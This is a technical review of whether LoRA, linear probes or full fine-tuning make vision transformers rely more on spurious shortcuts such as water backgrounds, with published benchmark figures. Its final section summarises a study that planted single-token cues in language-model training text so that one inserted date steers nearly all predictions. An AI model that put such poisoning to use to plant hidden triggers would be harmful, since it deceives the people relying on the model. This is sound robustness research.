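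Whether a shortcut is concentrated depends on the training images. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on generative models, treats a LoRA update as proportional to the sum of the gradients from all examples. It assumes that each gradient splits into a shortcut part and a task part. If this holds, a feature becomes strong when it produces a similar gradient in every image.

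Suppose water produces the same gradient direction in every photograph, while the birds come in eight equally common types, each with its own direction. If water and bird contribute equally to each photograph's gradient, the total for water is eight times the total for any one type of bird. The Waterbirds dataset may be somewhat like this, since it has four kinds of scenery and many species. A dataset with one species per class and very varied backgrounds would be closer to the reverse, with a larger total for each species than for any one background.

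The example simplifies LoRA training in two ways. First, LoRA minimizes the training loss, not the distance to the full fine-tuning update, so it may not find the best low-rank approximation of that update. Second, the example gives each feature its own output direction. In a two-class task, the error from every image reaches the last layer through the same vector, the difference between the head's two rows of weights. The gradient there has nearly rank 1 whatever mix of bird and lake it contains, so a rank-1 update can respond to both. The rank limit probably matters more in earlier layers and in tasks with many classes.

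On the other hand, an adapter whose rank looks high enough may still put most of its strength into one direction. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a stable rank much lower than their nominal rank. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. The full update in the example has rank 9 but a stable rank of 17/9, about 1.9, because the shortcut dominates it.

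### Simplicity bias and similarity bias

*On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, makes the most direct claim about which features each method favors. It reports that full fine-tuning has a strong simplicity bias whatever the task, meaning that it learns easy features first, while LoRA consistently favors features that were already common in the pretraining data, which the paper calls similarity bias. The abstract doesn't name the models or datasets or give effect sizes, so by itself it is weak evidence about vision transformers in particular. How well the claim applies to them depends partly on which models the full paper tested.

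If the claim is right, LoRA should readily use a shortcut that was common in pretraining, such as water. Full fine-tuning should use it too if it is easy to learn, so the claim doesn't settle which method would rely on it more. But LoRA should rely less than full fine-tuning on a small coloured mark that is easy to learn but rare in pretraining. Bird shapes, the core feature in Waterbirds, are also common in large photograph collections, so similarity bias might favour the bird as much as the water.

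Some findings from language models fit the idea. He et al. describe an instruction-tuning experiment in which LoRA models stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge, while fully fine-tuned models fit the new data more closely. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* proposes that LoRA works well because a bias toward low rank keeps its updates small and aligned with pretrained structure. Hu et al. suggest that LoRA's updates may amplify useful features that the pretrained model had learned but not emphasized. Those features could include shortcuts. None of this shows that a model relies more on a familiar shortcut than on an equally familiar core feature.

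There is more evidence on simplicity bias in image models, but "simple" has several meanings. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures a preference for low-frequency content, the smooth, large-scale variation in an image. After fine-tuning, this preference was substantially stronger in ViT-B/16 than in two ResNets. Open water is mostly low-frequency, so it might be an especially easy cue for a ViT. A watermark with sharp edges can also be an easy cue, but it wouldn't be simple by this measure.

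The optimizer can also affect which features a network learns. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data in which one feature was enough for a linear decision boundary and a second feature allowed a better, nonlinear one. Gradient descent learned the linear boundary, while Adam learned the nonlinear one. In their experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, Adam also reached higher worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent. A comparison between LoRA trained with Adam and full fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent could therefore show a difference in simplicity bias caused only by the optimizers.

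### Feature distortion

Full fine-tuning can also damage useful pretrained features, an effect known as feature distortion. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) summarizes the argument Kumar and colleagues made in 2022. Fine-tuning updates features only along the directions that appear in the new training images. The head adjusts to the updated features, so it no longer fits the features of images where other directions matter. A randomly initialized head makes this worse, because the features start to adapt to head weights that will soon change. Kumar and colleagues proposed training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there, so that the features need to change less.

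Trivedi and colleagues tested how much each procedure relies on an easy shortcut. They made "dominoes" by joining a CIFAR-10 picture, such as a bird, to a handwritten digit. The picture determined the label, but in training the digit matched it 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. The model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The test pictures came from STL-10, a different collection, with either matching or random digits:

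| Method | 95% correlation: matching digits | 95%: random digits | 100% correlation: matching digits | 100%: random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.6% | 79.1% | 95.1% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 98.1% | 60.2% | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | 97.9% | 84.2% | 95.9% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 91.2% | 18.2% | 94.4% | 10.6% |

The fully fine-tuned model relied on the shortcut much more than the probe on frozen features did. At 95% correlation, it lost 38 points when the digits became random, while the probe lost 12.5. Pretraining still helped, since the network trained from scratch lost 73 points.

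At 95% correlation, probing before tuning gave the best accuracy with random digits. Trivedi and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the features moderately can reduce simplicity bias. But the model's accuracy also improved with matching digits, and it fell 13.7 points from matching to random digits, slightly more than the probe's did. The improvement may come mostly from recognizing the pictures better.

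Trivedi and colleagues didn't test LoRA. If LoRA changes the pretrained features less than full fine-tuning does, its results on new shortcuts should be closer to those of the linear probe. Handwritten digits are presumably rare in ImageNet, so the dominoes are a reasonable model of a shortcut that first appears in the fine-tuning data. For a shortcut that was common in pretraining, such as water, less distortion would tend to preserve the probe's reliance on it. Trivedi and colleagues also warn that if the probe finds a good solution using only simple features, later gradients may not reach the complex ones. In that case, probing before fine-tuning could make the shortcut harder to remove.

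Feature change isn't always harmful. Trivedi and colleagues measured it with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that is 1 when the features haven't changed. On a task with sketches, full fine-tuning lowered CKA to 0.61 and reached only 45.2% accuracy on other styles of image, while probing before fine-tuning kept CKA at 0.92 and reached 79.9%. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning also lowered CKA considerably, to 0.68, but it had the best accuracy on STL-10, 89.6% against 81.9% for the probe. A researcher comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning could report CKA alongside worst-group accuracy. If LoRA relied less on a new shortcut without keeping its features closer to the originals, feature distortion would be a poor explanation for the difference.

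A network can also keep its pretrained features and improve them. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyses diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature has its own chain of weights. Starting with smaller weights in the earlier layers let the network reuse and refine its features, which helped on tasks that needed only some of them. The theory doesn't cover LoRA or shortcuts, but recognizing a bird without using the background also requires only some of the pretrained features.

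### Intruder dimensions

Similarity bias and feature distortion both suggest that LoRA stays close to the pretrained model, but the weights of LoRA-tuned language models give some reason to doubt this. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. They call a singular vector of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every pretrained singular vector is below a chosen threshold.

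LoRA models often had intruders among the ten strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but there were none at rank 2,048 after training on mathematics. Higher learning rates produced more intruders in the smaller RoBERTa-base. Training only B sharply reduced their number, as one would expect if the growth of strong directions in both A and B helps create them.

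Shuttleworth and colleagues conjecture that intruders are highly specific to the fine-tuning task, because LoRA learns them only from the task's small dataset. If so, LoRA could readily store a new shortcut in them, and could learn an unfamiliar mark at least as strongly as full fine-tuning does. Similarity bias predicts the opposite. The conjecture predicts little about a shortcut that was common in pretraining, since existing singular vectors may already represent it.

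Intruders may conflict with similarity bias less than they seem to, because an intruder may combine familiar features in a new way. The pretrained singular vectors of a square, full-rank matrix span the whole space, so every intruder is a combination of them. An equal mix of nine has a cosine similarity of only 1/3 with each, and in a layer of width 768, an equal mix of all 768 has a similarity of only 1/√768, or about 0.036, with each. An intruder's presence therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned an unfamiliar feature.

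Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested the effect of weakening intruders. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they scaled the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the damage to the model's performance on its pretraining data fell by 33.3%. But in a rank-1 RoBERTa model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scaling intruders down to 10% reduced accuracy by 18.7%. None of these tests separated shortcuts from core features. To do that in a vision transformer, one could similarly weaken the intruders and measure worst-group accuracy. If the intruders encoded the shortcut, accuracy should rise for waterbirds on land and fall for waterbirds on water.

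LoRA models generally forgot less of their pretraining than fully fine-tuned models, even when both were equally accurate on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA models with many intruder dimensions forgot more. The learning rate, as well as the method, may therefore affect how much a LoRA model keeps of its pretrained features, including shortcuts.

### When pretraining slows LoRA

Similarity bias suggests that LoRA learns familiar features more easily. A mathematical model by Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, gives a reason to expect the reverse in some cases. They study a single-index model, in which the correct answer depends on only one direction w* in the input. With x for the input:

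target: φ(w*·x)

adapted model: σ((μw* + uw)·x)

In these formulas, φ and σ are fixed functions (σ is not a singular value here). The frozen, pretrained part is μw*, where μ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the right direction pretraining has supplied. The formulas reduce LoRA to a trainable direction w and strength u. Both u and the overlap between w and w* start near zero.

When both functions are linear, the missing part of the solution is (1 − μ)w*. Better pretraining (higher μ) leaves a smaller error, which weakens the signal that turns w toward w*. The adapted model therefore starts out more accurate but takes longer to finish learning. The paper's formula for the linear case gives an early search phase about 21 times as long at μ = 0.9 as at μ = 0.5.

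For several common functions, stronger pretraining slowed LoRA in much the same way, although a small amount of pretraining helped slightly for ReLU. For some less common functions, LoRA never left the search phase at certain values of μ. Training on squared labels removed that obstacle, and in the linear case it made stronger pretraining helpful. Whether stronger pretraining slows LoRA therefore depends on the function and the labels.

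Nwemadji and colleagues also trained small vision transformers. They pretrained one on handwritten letters, saved checkpoints along the way, and used LoRA to adapt each checkpoint to pictures of clothing. After 100 epochs of fine-tuning, checkpoint 5 reached 80.2% and checkpoint 100 reached 77.5%, even though checkpoint 100 was better at recognizing letters. Adapting from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers showed a similar pattern, with 40.3% for the earliest checkpoint and 35.6% for the latest. They report no matching runs with full fine-tuning, so the decline may not be specific to LoRA. Neither task had a deliberately planted shortcut.

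The theory suggests that LoRA would be slow to strengthen a shortcut that the pretrained model already uses heavily, and would roughly preserve it. LoRA would learn a new shortcut, with μ near zero, without this delay. But μ measures how much a feature already contributes to the prediction, and a pretrained ViT with a new head doesn't yet use water to predict anything. The theory also covers only one direction at a time, so it can't be used to predict which of two competing features LoRA would learn.

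Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, study a model closer to a transformer, a single attention head. They pretrain the head on plentiful artificial data, freeze it, and train a rank-1 LoRA update on far less data. The new task is the old one plus a single extra direction. In this setting, pretraining affects LoRA only through one noise term, and errors left over from pretraining make the extra direction harder to find.

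If that extra direction were a new shortcut, better pretraining would help LoRA learn it more accurately, just as it would for a core feature. In this model, a shortcut already in the frozen weights is preserved almost by construction, because the update has the form wwᵀ, which can strengthen the match between tokens along a direction but never weaken it. Ordinary LoRA doesn't have this restriction, since BA can subtract from W₀. Duranthon and colleagues also found that, even in a model this simple, the adapted model could have a low test error but recover the extra direction poorly.

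### Testing the accounts against each other

The accounts differ most over a shortcut that is new to the model. Similarity bias and feature distortion both suggest that LoRA would rely on it less than full fine-tuning, while intruder dimensions suggest that LoRA could learn it just as strongly or more so. An experiment could use two versions of a bird photograph dataset, one with a water background as the shortcut and the other with an artificial mark that is rare in pretraining. Both shortcuts would agree with the label equally often. The experiment would run the three-model comparison on each version with the same optimizer, and add a LoRA model with A frozen to test the effect of growth in both matrices.

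Water and the mark would also have to be about equally easy to learn. Otherwise, if full fine-tuning relied more on the mark, the reason could be either that the mark is simpler or that it is new. A rough check would be to train a small network from scratch to detect each shortcut and compare how quickly it learns. One could then make the mark fainter or smaller until the two were similarly easy to learn.

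## Results on shortcut benchmarks: frozen, LoRA and fully fine-tuned models

Published worst-group accuracies show that frozen, LoRA and fully fine-tuned vision transformers can all rely heavily on a shortcut. It is much harder to tell whether LoRA models rely on it more than fully fine-tuned ones do, because most of these accuracies come from separate studies with different checkpoints and training recipes, and results for the same method can differ by 20 points between studies.

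*FiLoRA* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison by testing both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It removes a spurious feature from the input and measures how often the prediction stays the same. Predictions were unstable under both methods, and performance fell sharply even when the feature was only mildly suppressed. But both methods are baselines for the paper's own adapter, and a third baseline is prompting, so the models presumably accept text instructions, unlike ordinary image classifiers. Agreement between predictions also differs from worst-group accuracy, because removing the feature may change a wrong answer into a right one.

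### Frozen features

CLIP and SigLIP 2 are encoders trained on pairs of images and captions. They can classify an image "zero-shot", with no training on the task, by comparing its vector with the vectors of short texts that name the classes. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested the ViT-B/16 version of each on Waterbirds this way. SigLIP 2 had an average accuracy of 72.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 50.9%, and CLIP had 74.5% and 51.3%. Random guessing between the two classes would give about 50%.

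These zero-shot classifiers were built without Waterbirds photographs, so the dataset's 95% correlation can't explain their errors. The encoders may have learned to associate birds with scenery in pretraining. The wording of the class names may also matter, since "landbird" is probably rare in captions. A zero-shot score is therefore a poor substitute for a linear probe, whose head is trained on the same biased photographs as the LoRA model.

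Zaazou and Thomas also examined how the encoders represent scenery. They pasted cut-out objects onto random backgrounds and computed three vectors of length 1: v_a for the object alone, v_b for the background alone and v_ab for the combined scene. Their score is the cosine similarity between the scene and the sum of its parts:

S = cos(v_ab, v_a + v_b)

Among the ViT-B/16 encoders, SigLIP 2 averaged 0.91 over 300,000 scenes, CLIP 0.82, the model with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K 0.75, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that SigLIP 2 and CLIP encode backgrounds strongly, which may account for their errors on Waterbirds.

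A high S is only limited evidence for this, because an encoder that ignored the background completely could also produce one. For such an encoder, v_ab = v_a and S = √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine similarity between v_a and v_b. S would be 0.71 when c = 0, and 0.91 when c = 0.66. Zaazou and Thomas note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the vector space in these models, so c may well be high. Comparing v_ab for one object on two different backgrounds would be a more direct test.

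If the encoder represents each scene as a sum of its parts, a linear head with weights w gives the scene a score proportional to w·v_a + w·v_b, where v_a and v_b are the vectors for the parts. The head could ignore the background if w were orthogonal to the directions in which backgrounds differ. Training on Waterbirds mostly pushes w away from this solution because water predicts the label so well. Classifiers that share a frozen encoder can therefore rely on the background a lot or a little, depending on how their heads were trained.

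Image cropping also affects worst-group accuracy. *$A^2$* (2026) reports DINOv2 results on Waterbirds for several types of crop. With ViT-S, the small version, worst-group accuracy was 32.4% with random crops and 78.7% with a centre crop. The birds tend to be in the middle of the frame, so a centre crop keeps the bird and removes some of the background. ViT-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters, reached 94.9% with a centre crop. The paper lists these results separately from methods trained on Waterbirds, so the classifiers may have been trained on less biased images. If so, the results show how accurate a classifier using DINOv2 features can be, but a probe trained on the biased Waterbirds images might do much worse.

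*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 87.9%, in a row labelled "SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16". This is the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet-50, not a frozen-feature baseline. SigLIP 2 only determined how often each photograph appeared in training.

### Full fine-tuning against a linear probe

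In an older study, *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal and Li (2023) trained three sizes of ViT on Waterbirds, each both as a linear probe and with full fine-tuning, so the two baselines start from the same ImageNet-21k checkpoints. They did the same with BiT, a family of large ResNets. Full fine-tuning minimized the average loss, with no special treatment of the rare groups.

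| Model | Probe: average | Probe: worst group | Full fine-tuning: average | Full fine-tuning: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.5% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 89.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.2% | 35.9% | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 82.3% | 0.1% | 89.5% | 71.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 90.5% | 68.3% | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 88.5% | 64.9% | 94.1% | 77.5% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 88.6% | 62.1% | 92.1% | 75.1% |

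Full fine-tuning did better on the worst group in every row. For ViT-B/16, the group gap also shrank from 21.2 points to 7.5. By both measures, the fully fine-tuned model relied less on the background than the frozen-feature baseline.

Trivedi and colleagues found the opposite with pictures joined to handwritten digits, where full fine-tuning relied on the shortcut far more than the probe did. One plausible reason is that digits were new to their network, while water is common in ImageNet. A probe can use only the frozen features, which would represent water well but digits poorly. Full fine-tuning can strengthen whichever feature reduces the remaining errors, and on Waterbirds those errors come mostly from birds on the wrong background. The two experiments also used different networks and core features, so this explanation needs a direct test. If it is right, a method that stays close to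 the pretrained features would rely on water more than full fine-tuning does.

Underfitting by the probes could also explain part of the gain from full fine-tuning. On the worst group of the training data, the ViT-B/16 probe reached only 80.3% and the ViT-S/16 probe 39.3%, while full fine-tuning of both models reached 100%. But BiT-M-R50x3 fitted every training group perfectly under both methods, and full fine-tuning still did 12 points better on the worst test group. Changing the features therefore seems to do more than improve the fit to the training data.

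The ViT-Ti/16 probe is an extreme case. Its average accuracy of 82.3% is not far above the 77.8% a classifier would get by labelling every test image "landbird", so its features may be too weak to identify waterbirds. However, the background still affects its predictions. If the average counts every test image once, the probe made about 1,026 errors, of which about 641 were waterbirds on land. Even if all the other errors were waterbirds on water, it classified at least 40% of that group correctly, compared with almost none of the waterbirds on land.

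Ghosal and Li also placed each bird on both land and water. Among the images the model had classified correctly, they measured how often it kept its answer when the background changed. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 did so in 93.9% of cases. The test used 11,788 pairs, exactly the number of photographs in CUB, so it apparently included the 4,795 birds from the training set. The model may have memorized some of those birds, which could make the score too high.

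Ghosal and Li also computed a confidence score for photographs of land and water without birds, setting the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary Waterbirds images. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 accepted 56.8% of the empty scenes, compared with 79.5% for ViT-Ti/16 and 96.0% for BiT-M-R50x3. Even a model with 89.3% worst-group accuracy can therefore give a bare lake a score similar to that of a bird photograph. But the models had no training in rejecting such pictures, so the result doesn't show that the lake would outweigh a bird that is present.

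Knowing where a shortcut develops in a network might help predict LoRA's effect. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates two processes in fine-tuned vision models, encoding the shortcut and forgetting the core feature. Both were spread across layers. Earlier blocks contributed mostly to encoding the shortcut and later blocks to forgetting the core feature, although the encoding pattern varied with the dataset and architecture. LoRA on the query and key matrices changes every layer of a ViT, so it could affect both processes. Its frozen weights might limit the forgetting, but the paper doesn't establish this.

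### Pretraining and rare examples

The amount of pretraining data had a large effect in Ghosal and Li's experiments. They compared checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images, and ImageNet-21k, with 12.8 million by their count. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds after full fine-tuning:

| Model | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base (transformer) | 69.6% | 82.5% |
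| DeiT-III-Small (transformer) | 65.1% | 76.2% |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 61.7% | 87.5% |
| Swin-Tiny (transformer) | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| BiT R50x3 (convolutional) | 60.3% | 80.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 66.1% | 76.7% |

All of these models classified every training image correctly, so they differed only on new bird images. Without pretraining, ViT-B/16 also fitted the training set perfectly but scored 0.1% on the worst test group. Larger transformers did better after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, but after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, Swin-Base did slightly worse than the smaller Swin-Small.

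ImageNet-21k also has many more classes than ImageNet-1k, which may teach a network finer distinctions between birds. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of more detailed labels. The choice of checkpoint changed worst-group accuracy by 11 to 28 points.

Later work weakened the case that transformers are especially robust to spurious features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), which responded to an early version of Ghosal and Li's results, reported 88.9% worst-group accuracy with ConvNeXt Large, close to ViT-B/16's 89.3%. ConvNeXt Large is a convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Ghosal and Li's ConvNeXt-B scored about 12 points lower, so the size of the network, its extra training on ImageNet-1k or the fine-tuning recipe must matter too.

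A fully fine-tuned model also needs enough examples that conflict with the shortcut. Ghosal and Li cut Waterbirds to a quarter and then a tenth of its size, keeping the groups in about the same proportions, which reduced the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to 13 and then 5. The worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Base fell from 82.5% to 71.7% and then 60.6%. People often use LoRA when they have little data, so 82.5% would be an optimistic reference for a project with 500 photographs. The study doesn't show whether LoRA would lose more or less accuracy than full fine-tuning as the data shrank.

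The rare groups also took longer to learn. When Ghosal and Li fine-tuned ViT-S/16, its average training loss was close to zero after 20 epochs, but the loss on the rare groups levelled off only after 40. Average test accuracy stopped improving after 30 epochs, while accuracy on the rare groups kept rising until about 50. Stopping a run when average accuracy levels off would therefore make full fine-tuning look more reliant on the shortcut than it would be after longer training.

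### Plain LoRA at rank 16

*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* reports group results for a ViT-B/16 with ordinary LoRA, the baseline for the factorized adapter the paper proposes. The baseline applies LoRA at rank 16 to the query and key matrices. The model was trained for 30 epochs with AdamW and a batch size of 128.

| Dataset | Average | Worst group | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.4 ± 0.8% | 75.5 ± 0.9% | 14.9 points |
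| Animals | 88.2 ± 1.2% | 54.8 ± 8.1% | 33.4 points |
| CelebA | 96.1 ± 0.02% | 40.0 ± 3.5% | 56.1 points |

The CelebA result shows most clearly that a LoRA model can rely on a shortcut. Its average accuracy of 96.1% means about 780 errors in 19,962 test images. The group with 40.0% accuracy must be the 180 blond men, because a 60% error rate on any other group would produce far more than 780 errors. Blond men therefore account for about 108 errors. Even if the remaining 672 were all on blond women, the model would have recognized about 73% of the 2,480 blond women, so it was at least 33 points better at recognizing blond hair on women than on men.

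That calculation shows that the model is not equally bad at recognizing blond hair on everyone. It is also a lower bound, since some of the 672 errors were probably on people without blond hair. The two groups may differ in more than gender, for example in hair length or how clearly the hair is blond, but those differences could be part of the shortcut.

The same reasoning is inconclusive for Waterbirds. If the average counts each image once, LoRA made about 557 errors. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, about 157 of those errors were in that group. Enough of the other 400 could have been on waterbirds on water for the model to have done almost as badly there, which would mean it had trouble with waterbirds on either background. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so some of the 14.9-point gap could come from class imbalance. Accuracy for all four groups would settle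 the question, but the paper gives only the worst group and the average.

On Animals, worst-group accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, but it varies widely between runs, which makes it a weak reference point for another method.

None of the three datasets has a result for a linear probe or full fine-tuning in this paper. The figures show that LoRA models had large group gaps, but they can't show whether LoRA preserved or amplified the reliance. The omission is unfortunate because the paper did fully fine-tune ViT-B/16 on six ordinary image datasets:

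| Dataset | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 74.7% | 78.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 71.1% | 69.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.2% | 97.3% |

LoRA was on average 2 points less accurate than full fine-tuning, whereas Mai and colleagues, who tuned their methods carefully on smaller training sets, found it more accurate. If LoRA was also generally less accurate on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy could be lower than that of full fine-tuning even if it didn't rely more on the background.

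LoRA was ahead only on SUN397, where the task is to name the scene. It might preserve pretrained knowledge of scenery better than full fine-tuning does. Such knowledge would help on SUN397, but on Waterbirds the scenery is the shortcut. A single dataset is very weak evidence for this, and the 1.8-point difference could have other causes, such as overfitting by the fully fine-tuned model.

The learning rate is another reason for caution, because the image experiments used a rate ten times the one the paper used for LoRA on speech. The best rate can differ between tasks, so this one isn't necessarily too high, but the results don't show how group accuracy would change at a lower rate.

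### Why the figures can't simply be subtracted

It is tempting to line up the results for ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and read off an answer. LoRA's 75.5% is above Ghosal and Li's probe at 68.3% and below their fully fine-tuned model at 89.3%. On that reading, LoRA reduced reliance relative to the frozen baseline and amplified it relative to full fine-tuning. A different full fine-tuning result changes the conclusion:

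| Model | Trained part | Worst group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | none (zero-shot) | 50.9% | Zaazou and Thomas |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | head | 68.3% | Ghosal and Li |
| Base-size ViT, ImageNet-21k | whole network | 69.9% | Ye and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | LoRA at rank 16, and head | 75.5% | *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | whole network | 89.3% | Ghosal and Li |

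The published figures don't establish whether LoRA does better or worse than full fine-tuning. LoRA is 13.8 points worse than Ghosal and Li's fully fine-tuned model but 5.6 points better than the one from Ye and colleagues. These two reference models differ by 19.4 points, although both are Base-size ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and trained on the average loss.

Random variation between runs is too small to explain such differences. Ghosal and Li report a standard deviation of 1.95 points over three runs. If LoRA's ± 0.9 is also a standard deviation over three runs, the 13.8-point difference has a standard error of only 1.2 points and would be highly significant by the usual test. But that test covers only the variation each team measured by repeating its own recipe, and the recipes differ in several ways.

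**Image size.** Ghosal and Li enlarged their images to 384 × 384 pixels for fine-tuning, which gives 576 patches. The trainable share of 0.7240% in *Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* is consistent with a network that takes 224 × 224 images, which gives 196 patches. Ghosal and Li's fully fine-tuned model therefore probably had almost three times as many patches covering the same bird, which could make small details such as a beak or webbed feet easier to recognize.

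**Optimizer and training length.** Ghosal and Li used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, while the LoRA study used AdamW. In experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, Adam gave higher worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent, so the choice of optimizer might favour LoRA. Training for 30 epochs might put LoRA at a disadvantage if the rare groups in that study also need about 50 epochs.

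Many training recipes use data augmentation, which alters the images at random, for example by changing their colours or cropping them. Ghosal and Li tested several augmentation methods with full fine-tuning. Adding RandAugment, which applies random image transformations, raised the worst-group accuracy of DeiT-III-Small from 76.2% to 81.2%. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Adding it lowered the worst-group accuracy of BiT-M-R50x1 from 75.1% to 40.8%, although it slightly helped DeiT-III-Small. The drop may have occurred because a pasted rectangle showing only lake can count towards the waterbird label.

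Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected the results. DeiT-III-Small scored 77.7% on the worst group with a weight decay of 0.05 and 74.0% with 0.5. Differences of this size would be easy to mistake for an effect of LoRA.

The standard ResNet-50 baseline shows the combined effect of such choices. Its reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after ordinary training ranges from 60.0% (Sagawa and colleagues) to 74.6% (Yazdan Parast and colleagues), with Jo and colleagues listing 62.6%, even though the dataset name, architecture and training objective are the same each time.

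CelebA results can't be used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning when the tasks differ. Ghosal and Li report 94.1% worst-group accuracy for a fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16, compared with 40.0% for the LoRA model, but their model recognizes gray hair and the LoRA model recognizes blond hair. In their training data, 80% of the people with gray hair are men, while in the blond-hair task about 94% of the people with blond hair are women. The blond-hair task therefore has a stronger correlation as well as a different core feature.

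For blond hair, Jo and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 94.9% accuracy on average and 47.7% on the worst group, compared with 96.1% and 40.0% for the LoRA-adapted ViT. LoRA looks worse on the worst group, blond men, but the architectures differ, and the 7.7-point difference amounts to about 14 of the 180 pictures of blond men in the test set. The comparison does suggest that a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy on CelebA isn't peculiar to LoRA.

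Adding the missing baselines would take little compute. Training a probe, a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model on Waterbirds, each at five learning rates with three random seeds, would take 45 runs. At 30 epochs per run, they would process about 6.5 million images, roughly as many as five epochs of training on ImageNet-1k. Extending the runs to 50 epochs would raise the total to about 10.8 million and give the models more time to learn the rare groups.

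## Choosing the rank and the number of trained parameters

The published results for plain LoRA on Waterbirds, Animals and CelebA all come from adapters of rank 16, so they can't show whether a smaller or larger adapter would rely less on the shortcut. Training fewer parameters might help, because a small adapter can learn less of the bias in its training data. But a shortcut is often easy to learn, so a small adapter might learn it and little else. There is some evidence for both ideas, mostly from language models. The image studies below measured average performance or accuracy across demographic groups, not reliance on a known shortcut.

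### Cues planted in text

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) planted cues in training texts and fine-tuned language models on them with LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64. The five main models had 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The four tasks were judging film reviews (the IMDB dataset), classifying financial text, answering common-sense questions and naming a person's occupation from a biography.

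The cue was a date, a country name or an HTML tag. The team inserted it into the training texts of only one class, altering 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Each altered text received either one cue token or enough to equal 5% or 10% of its length. Following the cue therefore never caused an error in training, whereas 5% of the training images in Waterbirds conflict with the shortcut.

One token was enough to control almost all the predictions. In one experiment at rank 64, every training text of one class contained a date. The team then added a date to all 25,000 IMDB test texts. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 of them to class 0, and a model trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. The test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the first model classified at most 51.3% of them correctly.

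To study rank, the team compared balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on two test sets, one unaltered and one with cues inserted as in training. The table gives the difference in percentage points for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDB, with cues in half of the examples in one class. A larger difference suggests more reliance on the cue.

| Cue | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
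|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names, 10% of text length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of text length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates, 10% of text length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

As rank increased, the gap grew with a single country name or tag but shrank with heavy insertion. Single dates were an exception to the growth, at least in this model. A date such as 2014-09-25 probably reaches the model as several tokens, which may make it an easy cue even at rank 1.

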